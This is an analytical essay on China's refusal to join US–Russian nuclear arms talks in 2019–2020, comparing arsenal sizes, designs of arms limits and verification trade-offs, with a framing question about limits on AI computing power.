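# China's refusal of three-way nuclear arms control and what it implies for limits on AI

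## The 2019–2020 push for three-way nuclear talks and China's answer

In 2019 and 2020 the United States pressed China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. China refused, and its diplomats said the reason was that its arsenal was a small fraction of the size of the American or Russian one. Limits on artificial intelligence could put China in a similar position, since its developers have less computing power than American ones. It is unclear whether the weaker of two AI powers would likewise refuse a limit that locked in the gap.

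The nuclear dispute grew out of a treaty that was about to expire. The treaty counted some weapons and not others, which explains much of the argument that followed.

### What New START limited

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons, in 2010. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it by up to five more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, each country could have at most 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined total of 700 deployed land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. Both countries met these limits by the February 2018 deadline.

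The treaty also let each side check the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START fact sheet* (2021) lists 18 on-site inspections a year, regular exchanges of data, notifications when strategic weapons moved, and monitoring by each country's own satellites and other technical means. In one type of inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors picked a single missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. The host could cover the cones to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

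New START counts a warhead as deployed if it sits on a deployed missile, and counts each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead whatever it carries. Warheads in storage do not count, and neither do shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has many. These rules suited the United States and Russia, which keep hundreds of missiles armed and ready, but fitted China badly because analysts believe that it stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, in keeping with its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, China would have had 20 deployed warheads under the treaty's rules, one for each of its H-6K bombers, and none on long-range missiles. Wu Riqiang, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, similarly put the number of Chinese warheads that New START would count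 at "almost zero" (Wu 2019).

The comparison looks different for total warheads, which Washington wanted a treaty to cover. Chinese diplomats cited estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. SIPRI (2020) counts a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, a looser test than the treaty's. Deployed and stored warheads together make up a country's military stockpile, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads that await dismantlement. In SIPRI's yearbook, Kile and Kristensen (2020) gave the following approximate figures for January 2020 (the stockpile column is the sum of the two before it).

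| | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,750 | 2,050 | 3,800 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| Russia | 1,570 | 2,745 | 4,315 | 2,060 | 6,375 |
| China | 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 |

### Why Washington wanted China included

In 2019 New START had less than two years to run, and senior officials in Donald Trump's first administration did not want to extend it unchanged. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, complained that Cold War-style two-party arms talks made no sense in a world with several nuclear powers. He said in May 2019 that China stood outside any framework and could "build up to an unlimited level". Trump's own early remarks focused more on money. On 4 April 2019, sitting beside the Chinese vice-premier Liu He at the White House, he called it "ridiculous" that the United States, Russia and China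 were making hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of weapons and suggested that they stop together.

The idea became policy within the month. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Senate committee on 10 April that a future agreement needed "all of the parties that are relevant", and when a senator asked whom he meant, he named China, which he said "has large numbers". On 25 April, officials announced that Trump had ordered his staff to seek an agreement with Russia and China covering "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles" (Reif and Taheran, 2019, *U.S. Seeks Broader Nuclear Arms Pact*). The order was aimed at Russian weapons that no treaty limited and at China, which had never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces.

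Pompeo's "large numbers" were hard to reconcile with estimates at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Directs Russia-Chinese Arms Control Effort* (2019) compared them with June 2018 figures from the Federation of American Scientists, which estimated that the United States had 6,550 warheads, Russia 6,850 and China 280. Pompeo did not address the difference, and no one in the administration explained which Chinese weapons a treaty would limit or what the United States would offer in return.

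The better American argument was about the future size of China's arsenal. Trump said in a March 2020 statement that China was seeking "to at least double the size of its nuclear stockpile" over the next decade. The Pentagon's 2020 report on the Chinese military projected that the number of warheads on Chinese land-based missiles able to reach the United States would grow to roughly 200 within five years. If those forecasts were right, a treaty binding only the United States and Russia would leave out the one large power whose arsenal was growing.

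A three-way treaty would still have needed a numerical limit, and nobody had an attractive one. Thomas Countryman, who chaired the board of the Arms Control Association, told a House subcommittee in July 2019 that holding China to New START's ceilings would mean either "giving our blessing to a fivefold increase" in its arsenal or cutting American and Russian deployments to the Chinese level. He thought the White House knew this, and called the three-way plan a "poison pill" meant to stall until New START expired. His association was campaigning to extend New START, so his view of the motive is partisan. But his arithmetic is right, since the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads is a little more than five times the 290 warheads that analysts then estimated China had.

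### The refusals of 2019

Trump told reporters on 3 May 2019 that he had already raised the plan with the Chinese and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal". On 6 May, the next working day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said that China "will not participate in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement" (CNN, 2019). In remarks quoted in The Diplomat's *Thanks but no thanks* (2019), he said that China kept its force at the minimum that national security required and that there was "an order-of-magnitude difference" between that force and those of the United States and Russia. His colleagues repeated this reason for the next year and a half.

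Fu Cong, who ran the arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave the fullest statement of 2019 on 6 August, four days after the United States left a separate treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. According to the ministry's transcript, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), he called the gap between China's arsenal and those of the United States and Russia "huge" and doubted that it was "reasonable or even fair" to expect China to join reduction talks "at this stage". He said the United States and Russia, as the largest holders of nuclear weapons, had a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm, and that keeping their existing treaties and making further cuts would "create conditions" for others to join. He pointed out that France and Britain took the same position about their own small arsenals, and asked whether his questioners would call them hypocritical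 too. When a reporter reminded him that Trump had described both Moscow and Beijing as excited about a deal, Fu declined to say whether the president was wrong. He said China had no interest in taking part and "frankly, we don't think we are even in a position to participate".

### Billingslea, Vienna and the empty chairs

The United States tried again in 2020. At the end of February, Trump said that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to discuss arms control, and he promised a three-way proposal. On 5 March he announced that he would offer Russia and China "a bold new trilateral arms control initiative", without saying when. A Chinese spokesman turned it down the next day. *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that the spokesman also said China was "always open" to exchanges with the United States on strategic security,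 but that Beijing had not yet answered a December 2019 American invitation to begin such a two-way dialogue.

Trump's negotiator was Marshall Billingslea, a Treasury official whom the administration named special envoy for arms control on 10 April. He argued at the Hudson Institute in May that China was hiding the size of its build-up to intimidate the United States and its allies. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China’s Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, recall that he described the alternative to a deal by saying the United States knew how to win arms races and how to "spend the adversary into oblivion", which they found a strange remark for a diplomat.

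On 8 June 2020 Billingslea invited China to talks with Russia in Vienna. Hua Chunying, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, declined on 9 June. She called the American claim to be negotiating in good faith "extremely ridiculous and even surreal", as translated in DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020). Billingslea answered on Twitter that "Achieving Great Power status requires behaving with Great Power responsibility" and asked for an end to the "Great Wall of Secrecy". Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that China should decide for itself and that if it joined, Britain and France should too.

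When the talks opened on 22 June, the American delegation set places for China, which did not attend. Billingslea tweeted a photograph of the empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them and wrote "China is a no-show". Fu replied on Twitter, "What an odd scene", and wondered "how LOW you can go", a dig at the size of the American arsenal. A second ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, noted that the Americans had got the design of the flag wrong.

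Billingslea said in Brussels on 24 June that the United States would consider extending New START only "under select circumstances", which included progress towards a new agreement that involved China, covered every warhead and had strong verification. But Beijing still had no text to accept or reject. Reif and Bugos (2020) observed that summer, in *No Progress Toward Extending New START*, that the administration had not said what it wanted arms control with China to achieve, or what it would concede. The episode is therefore a limited precedent. China refused to join three-way talks and rejected the principle behind them, but nobody ever showed it a proposed ceiling, so its response to any particular number remains unknown.

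### "The next day"

Fu held a press conference in Beijing on 8 July 2020, two days after China joined the Arms Trade Treaty, a UN agreement on conventional weapons. He spent much of it explaining why China would not join the nuclear talks. He said the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's, and that if the United States agreed to shrink its arsenal to the size of China's, "China would be happy to participate the next day." He immediately added that everyone knew this would not happen. The quotation comes from a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post published as *China 'happy' to join nuclear talks if US cuts arsenal*.

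Fu's ratio is about right for total warheads. Dividing SIPRI's 5,800 American warheads by its 320 Chinese ones gives about 18, and dividing by 290, SIPRI's figure for China a year earlier, gives 20. Russia's total was also about 20 times China's. But roughly a third of the American warheads were retired. Military stockpiles exclude these, and by that measure the United States had about 12 times as many warheads as China. Fu had picked the measure that helped him most, though 12 to 1 still fits the phrase "order of magnitude". His offer would have required the United States to scrap about 94 per cent of its warheads to match China's total.

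Liu (2020), *外交部军控司司长傅聪:现阶段要求中方参与美俄核裁军谈判不现实*, is a longer Chinese account of the briefing that includes Fu's other objections. Fu said the Americans knew perfectly well that a huge gap existed in both quality and quantity, and were working to widen it, with plans to spend about $494 billion on nuclear forces between 2019 and 2029. He called the talk of a "China factor" a trick to draw attention away from an American exit from New START. He said China was prepared to discuss strategic stability and ways to reduce nuclear risk within the group of five nuclear powers that hold permanent seats on the Security Council, but he did not list cuts to China's own arsenal among the topics.

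The next day the US State Department said it "welcomes China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". At the ministry's briefing on 10 July, Zhao compared this to "a bright person who plays dumb", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The American response had some basis, since Fu had named a condition and diplomats sometimes take a rhetorical offer literally to see what happens, but nobody in Washington proposed to meet the condition.

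### October 2020 and the extension

The exchange hardened in the autumn. Speaking at the United Nations on 12 October, Geng, by then China's deputy permanent representative there, called the demand that China take part "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible". He said the United States wanted to shirk its own duty to disarm and gain "absolute military supremacy". China would "never participate in such a negotiation" and would not accept "any coercion or blackmail". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020) prints the passage next to Billingslea's argument from the same week that China, "totally unconstrained for the past three decades", had built between 1,000 and 2,000 medium-range missiles of 13 types. Billingslea also said that China was close to breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose sixth article obliges the parties to negotiate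 in good faith towards an end to the arms race.

Three days after Geng's speech, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Fu Cong Interviewed by the Russian Newspaper Kommersant* (2020), a summary whose wording is close to Geng's but slightly more open to talks. Fu said China would be ready to join international disarmament talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect in the foreseeable future. The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because Geng's "never" applied to the three-way talks that Washington was proposing, while Fu's condition concerned disarmament talks in general.

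By then the American negotiators had in practice turned back to Moscow. Russia proposed extending New START for one year. The United States would agree only if both countries also froze their total number of warheads, which would have capped Russia's tactical weapons for the first time. The freeze would have left neither country far behind, since their totals were within about ten per cent of each other. Including China in the same freeze would have fixed a ratio of about 18 to 1 against it.

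That negotiation produced no extension before Trump left office. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, the Biden administration and Russia extended it for the full five years, without Chinese participation or a warhead freeze. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What the officials argued and what analysts attribute to them

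In its official texts of 2019 and 2020, China objected that the gap between the arsenals was too large for joint reductions to make sense, that the largest holders ought to move first, and that the American proposal was a ploy to escape New START. Commentators often summarise this position as a refusal to have China's inferiority frozen, but that argument does not appear in the texts. Fu and Geng did accuse the United States of seeking military superiority, but by breaking free of treaties, not by using a treaty to preserve its lead.

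Fu also defended secrecy in the *Kommersant* interview. He said that American missile defences and new weapons had put the survival of China's force in doubt, so China had to "blur the size of its nuclear power appropriately" to keep its deterrent effective. This objection to having its weapons counted would apply to a high ceiling as much as to a low one.

Among Chinese writers of the period, Wu seems to have come closest to the freezing argument. He wrote in September 2019 that the purpose of nuclear arms control is strategic stability, "not to solidify anyone's global dominance". But he was proposing that all three countries acknowledge that they are vulnerable to one another's weapons, and in the surrounding paragraphs he worries more about American missile defence than the ratio of warheads. His practical objection to joining a treaty was that inspections of the US–Russian kind would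 undermine a force that depends on concealment and mobility. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was more welcoming. He told the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a new three-way treaty if the treaty counted total arsenals instead of deployed warheads, since this would show the commitment to disarmament that China expected of the other two. A state that mainly feared a permanent ranking would have little reason to want the full disparity written into a treaty, unless it expected the larger totals to fall.

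The freezing argument appears more plainly in the work of outside analysts, usually as an inference from China's behaviour. John Dotson, who edited the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, predicted in 2020 that Beijing would resist any limits until its forces had reached "parity, or near-parity" with those of the United States and Russia. But Fu had told reporters in August 2019 that China would "never aspire to reach the level" of the two larger arsenals. If Fu was right, Beijing should have given up little by accepting a ceiling well above its existing force but below the American one. Dotson's prediction implies instead that China would complain about disproportion only until its own buildup had removed it.

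## How an arms limit can fix the weaker side's place

The United States never said in 2019 or 2020 what number it wanted to hold China to. Depending on the number and what it counts, a limit can keep the smaller arsenal smaller or leave it room to catch up.

Most possible arms limits follow one of four designs. A freeze holds each side at its present level. A proportional cut reduces every arsenal by the same percentage. An equal ceiling sets the same limit for all parties, and the weaker side may build up towards it. In a leader's descent, the larger arsenals shrink until they match the smallest one. A limit on computing chips could also take any of these forms.

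### The arsenals in January 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives SIPRI's latest estimates. The last row of the table adds up its figures for ICBMs, submarine missiles and nuclear-capable bombers. This total excludes China's 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 missile.

| | United States | Russia | China | US figure for each Chinese one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
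| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 | 52 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 |
| Total inventory, with retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 8.1 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 | 0.8 |
| All long-range launchers and bombers | 745 | 592 | 567 | 1.3 |

Among warheads available for use, the United States leads China by about 6 to 1 and Russia leads China by about 7 to 1. The American lead was 12 to 1 in January 2020, so it has halved in six years without any treaty. The American lead in total inventories is higher, at about 8 to 1, because that count includes 1,342 retired American warheads and China has none.

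Other measures give very different gaps. The United States has about 50 times as many deployed warheads as China, although Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to the Chinese figure of 34. China has more ICBM launchers than either rival, so a freeze on those launchers alone would make its lead permanent. The effect of a freeze therefore depends on what it counts. The military stockpile is the fairest single measure, since it covers every usable warhead and leaves out retired ones.

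### Four designs, worked through

A freeze on military stockpiles would hold the United States at 3,700 warheads and China at 620, a 6-to-1 ratio, for as long as the agreement lasted. Halving both stockpiles would leave 1,850 and 310, at the same ratio. The absolute gap would fall from 3,080 warheads to 1,540, but a proportional cut can still be worse than a freeze for the weaker side if it plans only to retaliate, because it needs enough of its warheads to survive an attack. If one Chinese warhead in ten survived a first strike, China would have 62 left today and 31 after the cut. The attacker would still have six warheads for every Chinese one, so there is no obvious reason to expect a larger share to survive.

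The leading power may not like an arms limit either. After meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Reuters that it was very hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. Half of the American stockpile would still be three times as large as China's current one.

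An equal ceiling is better for the weaker side. Two days after the summit, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis suggested that all three countries adopt New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers as a political pledge. Lewis (2026) points out in *The 700 Club* that all three are already under it, so none would have to make cuts. SIPRI's figure of 745 for the United States is above the limit because it includes submarines in long-term maintenance and bombers that are not in service on a given day. Without them, the American total is about 690 at most.

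China would have 567 launchers and bombers if every one of its 320 new desert silos held a missile, but most of the silos seem to be empty. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that American intelligence has found ICBMs in only about a third of the silos at the new bases. The Arms Control Association explains that empty launchers did not count towards New START's limit of 700 deployed launchers and bombers. By that rule China has about 350, half the limit. *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites Lewis's judgement that China is unlikely to pass 700 even with every launcher loaded. It concludes that Beijing might find a pledge to stay within the limit acceptable.

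A ceiling on launchers does not limit warheads, as Lewis acknowledges, and this would help the United States more than China at first. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on its long-range missiles and another 1,325 or so in storage for the same missiles. It could nearly double its deployed missile warheads without adding a launcher. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, warns that without limits the United States and Russia could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. China could also put more warheads on each missile, but it would first have to make many of those warheads.

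A ceiling on warheads would close that route, and the objections to it come mainly from the leading powers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future*, some American experts think New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads will not be enough to deter Russia and China together. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, arguing that the treaty's limits were no longer relevant while one nuclear power was expanding so fast. The Hudson Institute's *Sino-Russian Ties Imperil Strategic Arms Control* adds that China's Foreign Ministry recognises that Washington and Moscow are unlikely to accept a common ceiling.

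There is also some disagreement about how a high ceiling would affect China. The American Security Project (2020) expected New START's limits to encourage China to build up to them. That would happen only if China wanted that many weapons. Defense One (2025) lists three possible endpoints for the build-up, and in one of them China levels off well short of 1,550 warheads. If it does, the ceiling would never constrain it, and inspections would be the only burden of joining.

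In 2020, Fu Cong said China would join arms talks the "next day" if the United States came down to its level. The cut this would require of the United States has since fallen from about 94 per cent of its total inventory to 88 per cent, or 83 per cent of its usable stockpile. China's build-up has made the condition a little easier to meet, though not easy enough for any American president to consider.

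Negotiators could also combine the designs. The Atlantic Council's *Toward Trilateral Arms Control* (2021) includes reductions that would depend on a Chinese freeze. If the United States halved its stockpile while China stayed at 620 warheads, the ratio would fall from 6:1 to about 3:1.

### When the trailing power should accept

A trailing power that receives an offer has to compare the gap it would have under the agreement with the gap it expects if it refuses. Agreements also remove some dangers and bring some costs. A simple condition for accepting is:

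V(deal) + D − I − R > V(no deal)

V(deal) is the value to the trailing power of the gap the agreement would lock in, and V(no deal) is the value of the gap it expects without an agreement. D is the danger the agreement removes, such as the risk and expense of an arms race. I is what the trailing power loses by letting inspectors in, and R is the risk that the other side cheats. This formula is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, and nobody could measure most of its terms.

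Rough numbers can help compare the designs. Suppose China's loss in points equals the ratio of American to Chinese warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If there is no deal and the American stockpile stays at 3,700, the ratio that year will be about 3.7 to 1. The table shows the net benefit (D − I − R) an agreement would need for China to prefer it to no deal.

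| Design | US–China ratio in 2030 | D − I − R must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Halving both | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Equal ceiling above 1,000 warheads | 3.7 | 0 |
| Halving the US stockpile, freezing China's | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Descent | 1.0 | −2.7 |

Under the equal ceiling, China would build what it would have built anyway, so the gap does not affect its decision, which depends only on whether the danger avoided outweighs the inspections and the risk of cheating. A negative number means that China would gain even if the inspections and the risk of cheating somewhat outweighed the danger avoided. The mixed design does surprisingly well, but this depends on the date. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* cites an American projection that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would bring the ratio down to about 2.5 to 1. In that case,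 a Chinese government willing to wait would do better by refusing the mixed design.

How a freeze affects the trailing power depends less on how weak it is today than on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. A freeze hurts a side that is catching up, because it gives up the gains it expected to make, and helps a side that is falling behind. A trailing power that is behind 6 to 1 and expects to slip to 8 to 1 would be better off with a freeze, and might sign one even if it disliked the inspections.

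The direction is not always clear, even for China. It is catching up in total warheads, but if the United States and Russia loaded their stored warheads onto missiles, China could fall further behind in deployed ones for some years. China also used to have a better alternative to a deal. The Center for Naval Analyses' *China in a World with No U.S.-Russia Treaty-Based Arms Control* (2019) describes the limits between Washington and Moscow as a security benefit that China had enjoyed for decades. China got that benefit without signing anything. It ended when New START expired in February 2026, which should have lowered V(no deal). This is the best reason to think China's answer might differ from the one it gave in 2020.

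The ratio is also a disputable measure of the gap. If China wants only enough warheads to survive a first strike and retaliate, as Fu's disavowal of parity in 2019 suggests, the ratio matters little to it once it has them, and a freeze would disadvantage it much less than the table implies. The Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, which appeared after the Shenzhen summit, argues instead that China will not join talks before reaching parity. It puts China's first target at about 1,780 warheads, the number that the United States and Russia each hold ready for use. On that reading, China wants the coercive power of a large arsenal, and any change in the ratio matters to it.

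The same condition applies to the leading power, with the signs on the gap reversed. A freeze appeals to a leader whose lead is shrinking, and it appeals more the earlier it comes. The Atlantic Council recommends pursuing arms control now and expects no near-term bargaining leverage from a US build-up. One side's gain on the gap is roughly the other's loss, so an agreement depends on there being a danger that both sides escape. This tension between shared gains and each side's wish for the best terms goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

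### Why inspection can sink a good deal

The two costs in the condition, I and R, are connected, and the best account of the connection is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019). Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle save the money by agreeing on the political settlement that the race would eventually produce. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. The problem is that the inspectors may also see things the state has reason to hide.

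In their model, one state (A) bargains round after round with another (B) over some disputed issues. In each round B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If B invests and A has not yet seen a new weapon, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A can answer cheating by withdrawing its concessions, by building weapons of its own or by going to war. B will keep to a deal without inspections only if

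δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both states the costs of arming and conflict, and it is the most A can offer B as a reward. The bracket is the chance that A finds out, either because the weapon appears or because A's monitoring catches a failed attempt. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. W is what B could get in a conflict with the new weapon, V is what B gets if A punishes it, and δ, which is below 1, discounts the next round. With invented values (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, W − V = 4, k = 0.2 and S = 1), the temptation is 0.52. If A catches one failed attempt in ten, B's expected loss is 0.25 and B cheats. If A catches six in ten, the expected loss is 0.61 and B complies.

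Opening up to inspectors raises τ, which makes the promise believable. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it. Past some level of openness, A gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected side is no longer safe. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two states arm. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

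Coe and Vaynman's cases fit this reasonably well. The superpowers discussed a freeze on their strategic weapons in 1964 but failed to agree. They succeeded in the similar SALT I talks a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at home. The resulting treaty relied on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile leaving without revealing the design of the others.

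The size of this problem depends on the design of the limit. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, so an equal ceiling on launchers needs no inspectors. Lewis sees this as an advantage, although ECFR warns that such a ceiling could become unstable without formal verification. A freeze or cut that covered the whole military stockpile would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to go to China's storage sites to count most of its warheads. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for a state where the government controls the press and the military runs the relevant sites. They do not apply this to China, but the description fits, and Fu's argument in 2020 that China had to blur the size of its force is consistent with their view.

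China could lower R, the risk that Washington cheats, by demanding thorough inspections, but the Americans would expect the same access in return, which would raise I. Amy Woolf reaches a similar judgement about all three powers in the arms control half of *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two Nuclear Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024). She thinks they are unlikely to negotiate any treaty that limits the size of their forces or gives insight into their plans, and she expects more from talks on stability and reducing risk.

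### Promises that a rising power cannot make

Coe and Vaynman build on earlier work about shifting power. In their summary, Robert Powell showed in 1993 that the costs of arming, and the shifts in power that come with it, can explain why states arm or fight to stop a rival from arming. A state that is catching up will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot credibly promise that it won't, so its rival has a reason to act early by racing or even attacking. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro narrowed this result in 2014, arguing that if everyone could see who was arming, the threat of certain punishment would prevent it, and that war of this kind therefore requires some secrecy. Coe and Vaynman add that a state hides its weapons because it cannot trust the inspecting side not to exploit what it sees.

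The theory predicts that a rising power will refuse a freeze offered without concessions, but not that it will refuse every freeze. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B gives up arming and A makes it more generous offers in return, so the rising side will give up its future growth if the offers are good enough. In 2020, the Trump administration never said what it would concede. The Atlantic Council lists some concessions that might interest China, including limits on American non-nuclear weapons, recognition as a nuclear superpower, and an American acknowledgement that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's weapons.

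The leading power also has a commitment problem, because it could stop paying once the trailing power's factories had closed. Coe and Vaynman assume that if a deal collapses, the trailing power can resume arming at the same cost and with the same chance of success as before. If restarting is slower and more expensive than continuing, the trailing power is in a worse position than their model implies, and it should ask for more at the start or insist on keeping its production lines open.

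Some of their other assumptions are standard in this kind of work: each state is a single rational actor, inspections cost nothing to run, and both sides know every value in the model except whether B is secretly arming. Only B can arm in the main version, but an online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the results to the case where both states can. Earlier scholars blamed failed negotiations mostly on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politicians fight over verification mainly because adequate inspections are too dangerous to accept. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues in her 2026 book that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

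*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once, as Richard Nixon did in negotiating the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman respond to this sort of point by arguing that even a government set on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so a deal ought to remain available. That may be right about the leading power, but a trailing power that thinks its rival is negotiating for advantage has good reason to suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it behind, and to put a high value on R.

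The assumption that both sides know each other's prospects fits the nuclear case least well. Nobody outside Beijing knows whether China intends to stop at 1,000 warheads or go on to 1,780. If it intends to stop at 1,000, it would give up little by accepting a freeze, but it has good reason not to say so, because a rival that expected a much larger arsenal would concede more to prevent it.

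## Why China refused, tested against what it did next

In 2020 outsiders could not tell whether China's stated reasons for refusing three-way talks were its real ones. Its conduct since makes that easier to judge. In the six years after Fu Cong offered to join "the next day", China roughly doubled its stockpile, opened nuclear talks with Washington and broke them off, and hosted the leaders of both larger nuclear powers at Shenzhen.

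Officials and analysts have offered five main explanations for the refusal. For each one, if it was the main reason, we would expect China to have behaved in a particular way afterwards.

| Explanation | What China should have done later |
| --- | --- |
| Disproportion: its arsenal was too small for joint limits to be fair | Soften its objection as the gap narrowed, and say what gap it could accept |
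| Secrecy: a small force is safer if nobody knows its size | Keep refusing inspections and declared numbers, accept measures that reveal neither, and relax as its force became harder to destroy |
| Distrust: Washington wanted an excuse to leave New START, or a way to hold China down | Negotiate once that motive had gone or relations had improved |
| A build-up already planned | Expand soon after refusing, and turn down any cap until it had finished |
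| Freedom for medium-range missiles | Resist any agreement covering those missiles, but show interest in one confined to intercontinental weapons |

China could have had all these reasons at once, and some of its later actions fit all of them. In September 2025, for example, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged the United States and Russia to resume implementing New START, according to CGTN's *China calls on U.S., Russia to uphold nuclear disarmament responsibilities* (2025). A government would want its rivals to stay under a cap whether it cared about disproportion, was protecting a small force, or was stalling so that it could enlarge that force.

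### The gap narrowed and the answer stayed the same

The disproportion between the arsenals is the easiest explanation to test, because the ratio has changed so much. By SIPRI's estimates, the American lead in usable warheads fell from about 12 to 1 in January 2020 to about 6 to 1 in January 2026. China's answer hardly changed. Fu told *Kommersant* in October 2020 that pressing China to join was "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible". Spokeswoman Mao Ning used the same three adjectives in November 2025, according to the translation in CCTV+'s *China rejects US call for joining nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2025). On 16 October 2026, after Trump said that he was consulting China and Russia about denuclearisation, she called the idea unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026).

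Mao also repeated the old reason, that China's forces are of a wholly different order of magnitude from those of the United States and Russia. Taken literally, this was true of military stockpiles in 2020 but no longer is. Even with retired warheads included, the American total is now only about eight times China's. The claim still holds for deployed warheads, at about 50 to 1, but Fu based his 2020 argument on total warheads. Mao may have meant the phrase loosely, since CCTV+ translated a similar remark of hers as "not on the same level".

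Fu's 2019 comparison of China with Britain and France, as holders of small arsenals, is also out of date. ECFR now expects China's force to grow far larger than either country's, even after the increases Britain and France have announced.

This doesn't prove that the objection was insincere. Six to one is a large gap, and Mao, like Fu in 2019, ruled out talks only "at this stage", which implies that China might join later. (*China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*, the English account from UA.News, leaves those words out.) But Beijing has never publicly named a ratio at which it would join, apart from Fu's demand that the United States come down to China's level. Without a stated threshold, objecting to the disproportion has the same practical effect as deciding to build first and talk afterwards.

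### Three silo fields

In 2021 foreign scholars revealed that China was building three large fields of missile silos at the same time. Projects of that size need long preparation, so Xi Jinping's government had probably decided on them by the time Billingslea photographed the empty chairs in Vienna, though nobody outside China knows when.

Fu may have been preparing for the silos to be discovered. In the summary of his *Kommersant* interview that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, he hoped that outsiders would take an unbiased view of China's efforts to strengthen its strategic capacity, which he attributed to "security and reliability concerns". According to Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who used to work in Beijing, Chinese state media responded to the discovery by saying that the silos were windmills, and the government refrained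 from commenting (*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, 2024). Officials later denied that China was expanding its forces significantly, but acknowledged modernising them "for reliability and safety reasons". Fu had used nearly the same phrase before anyone publicly reported the silos.

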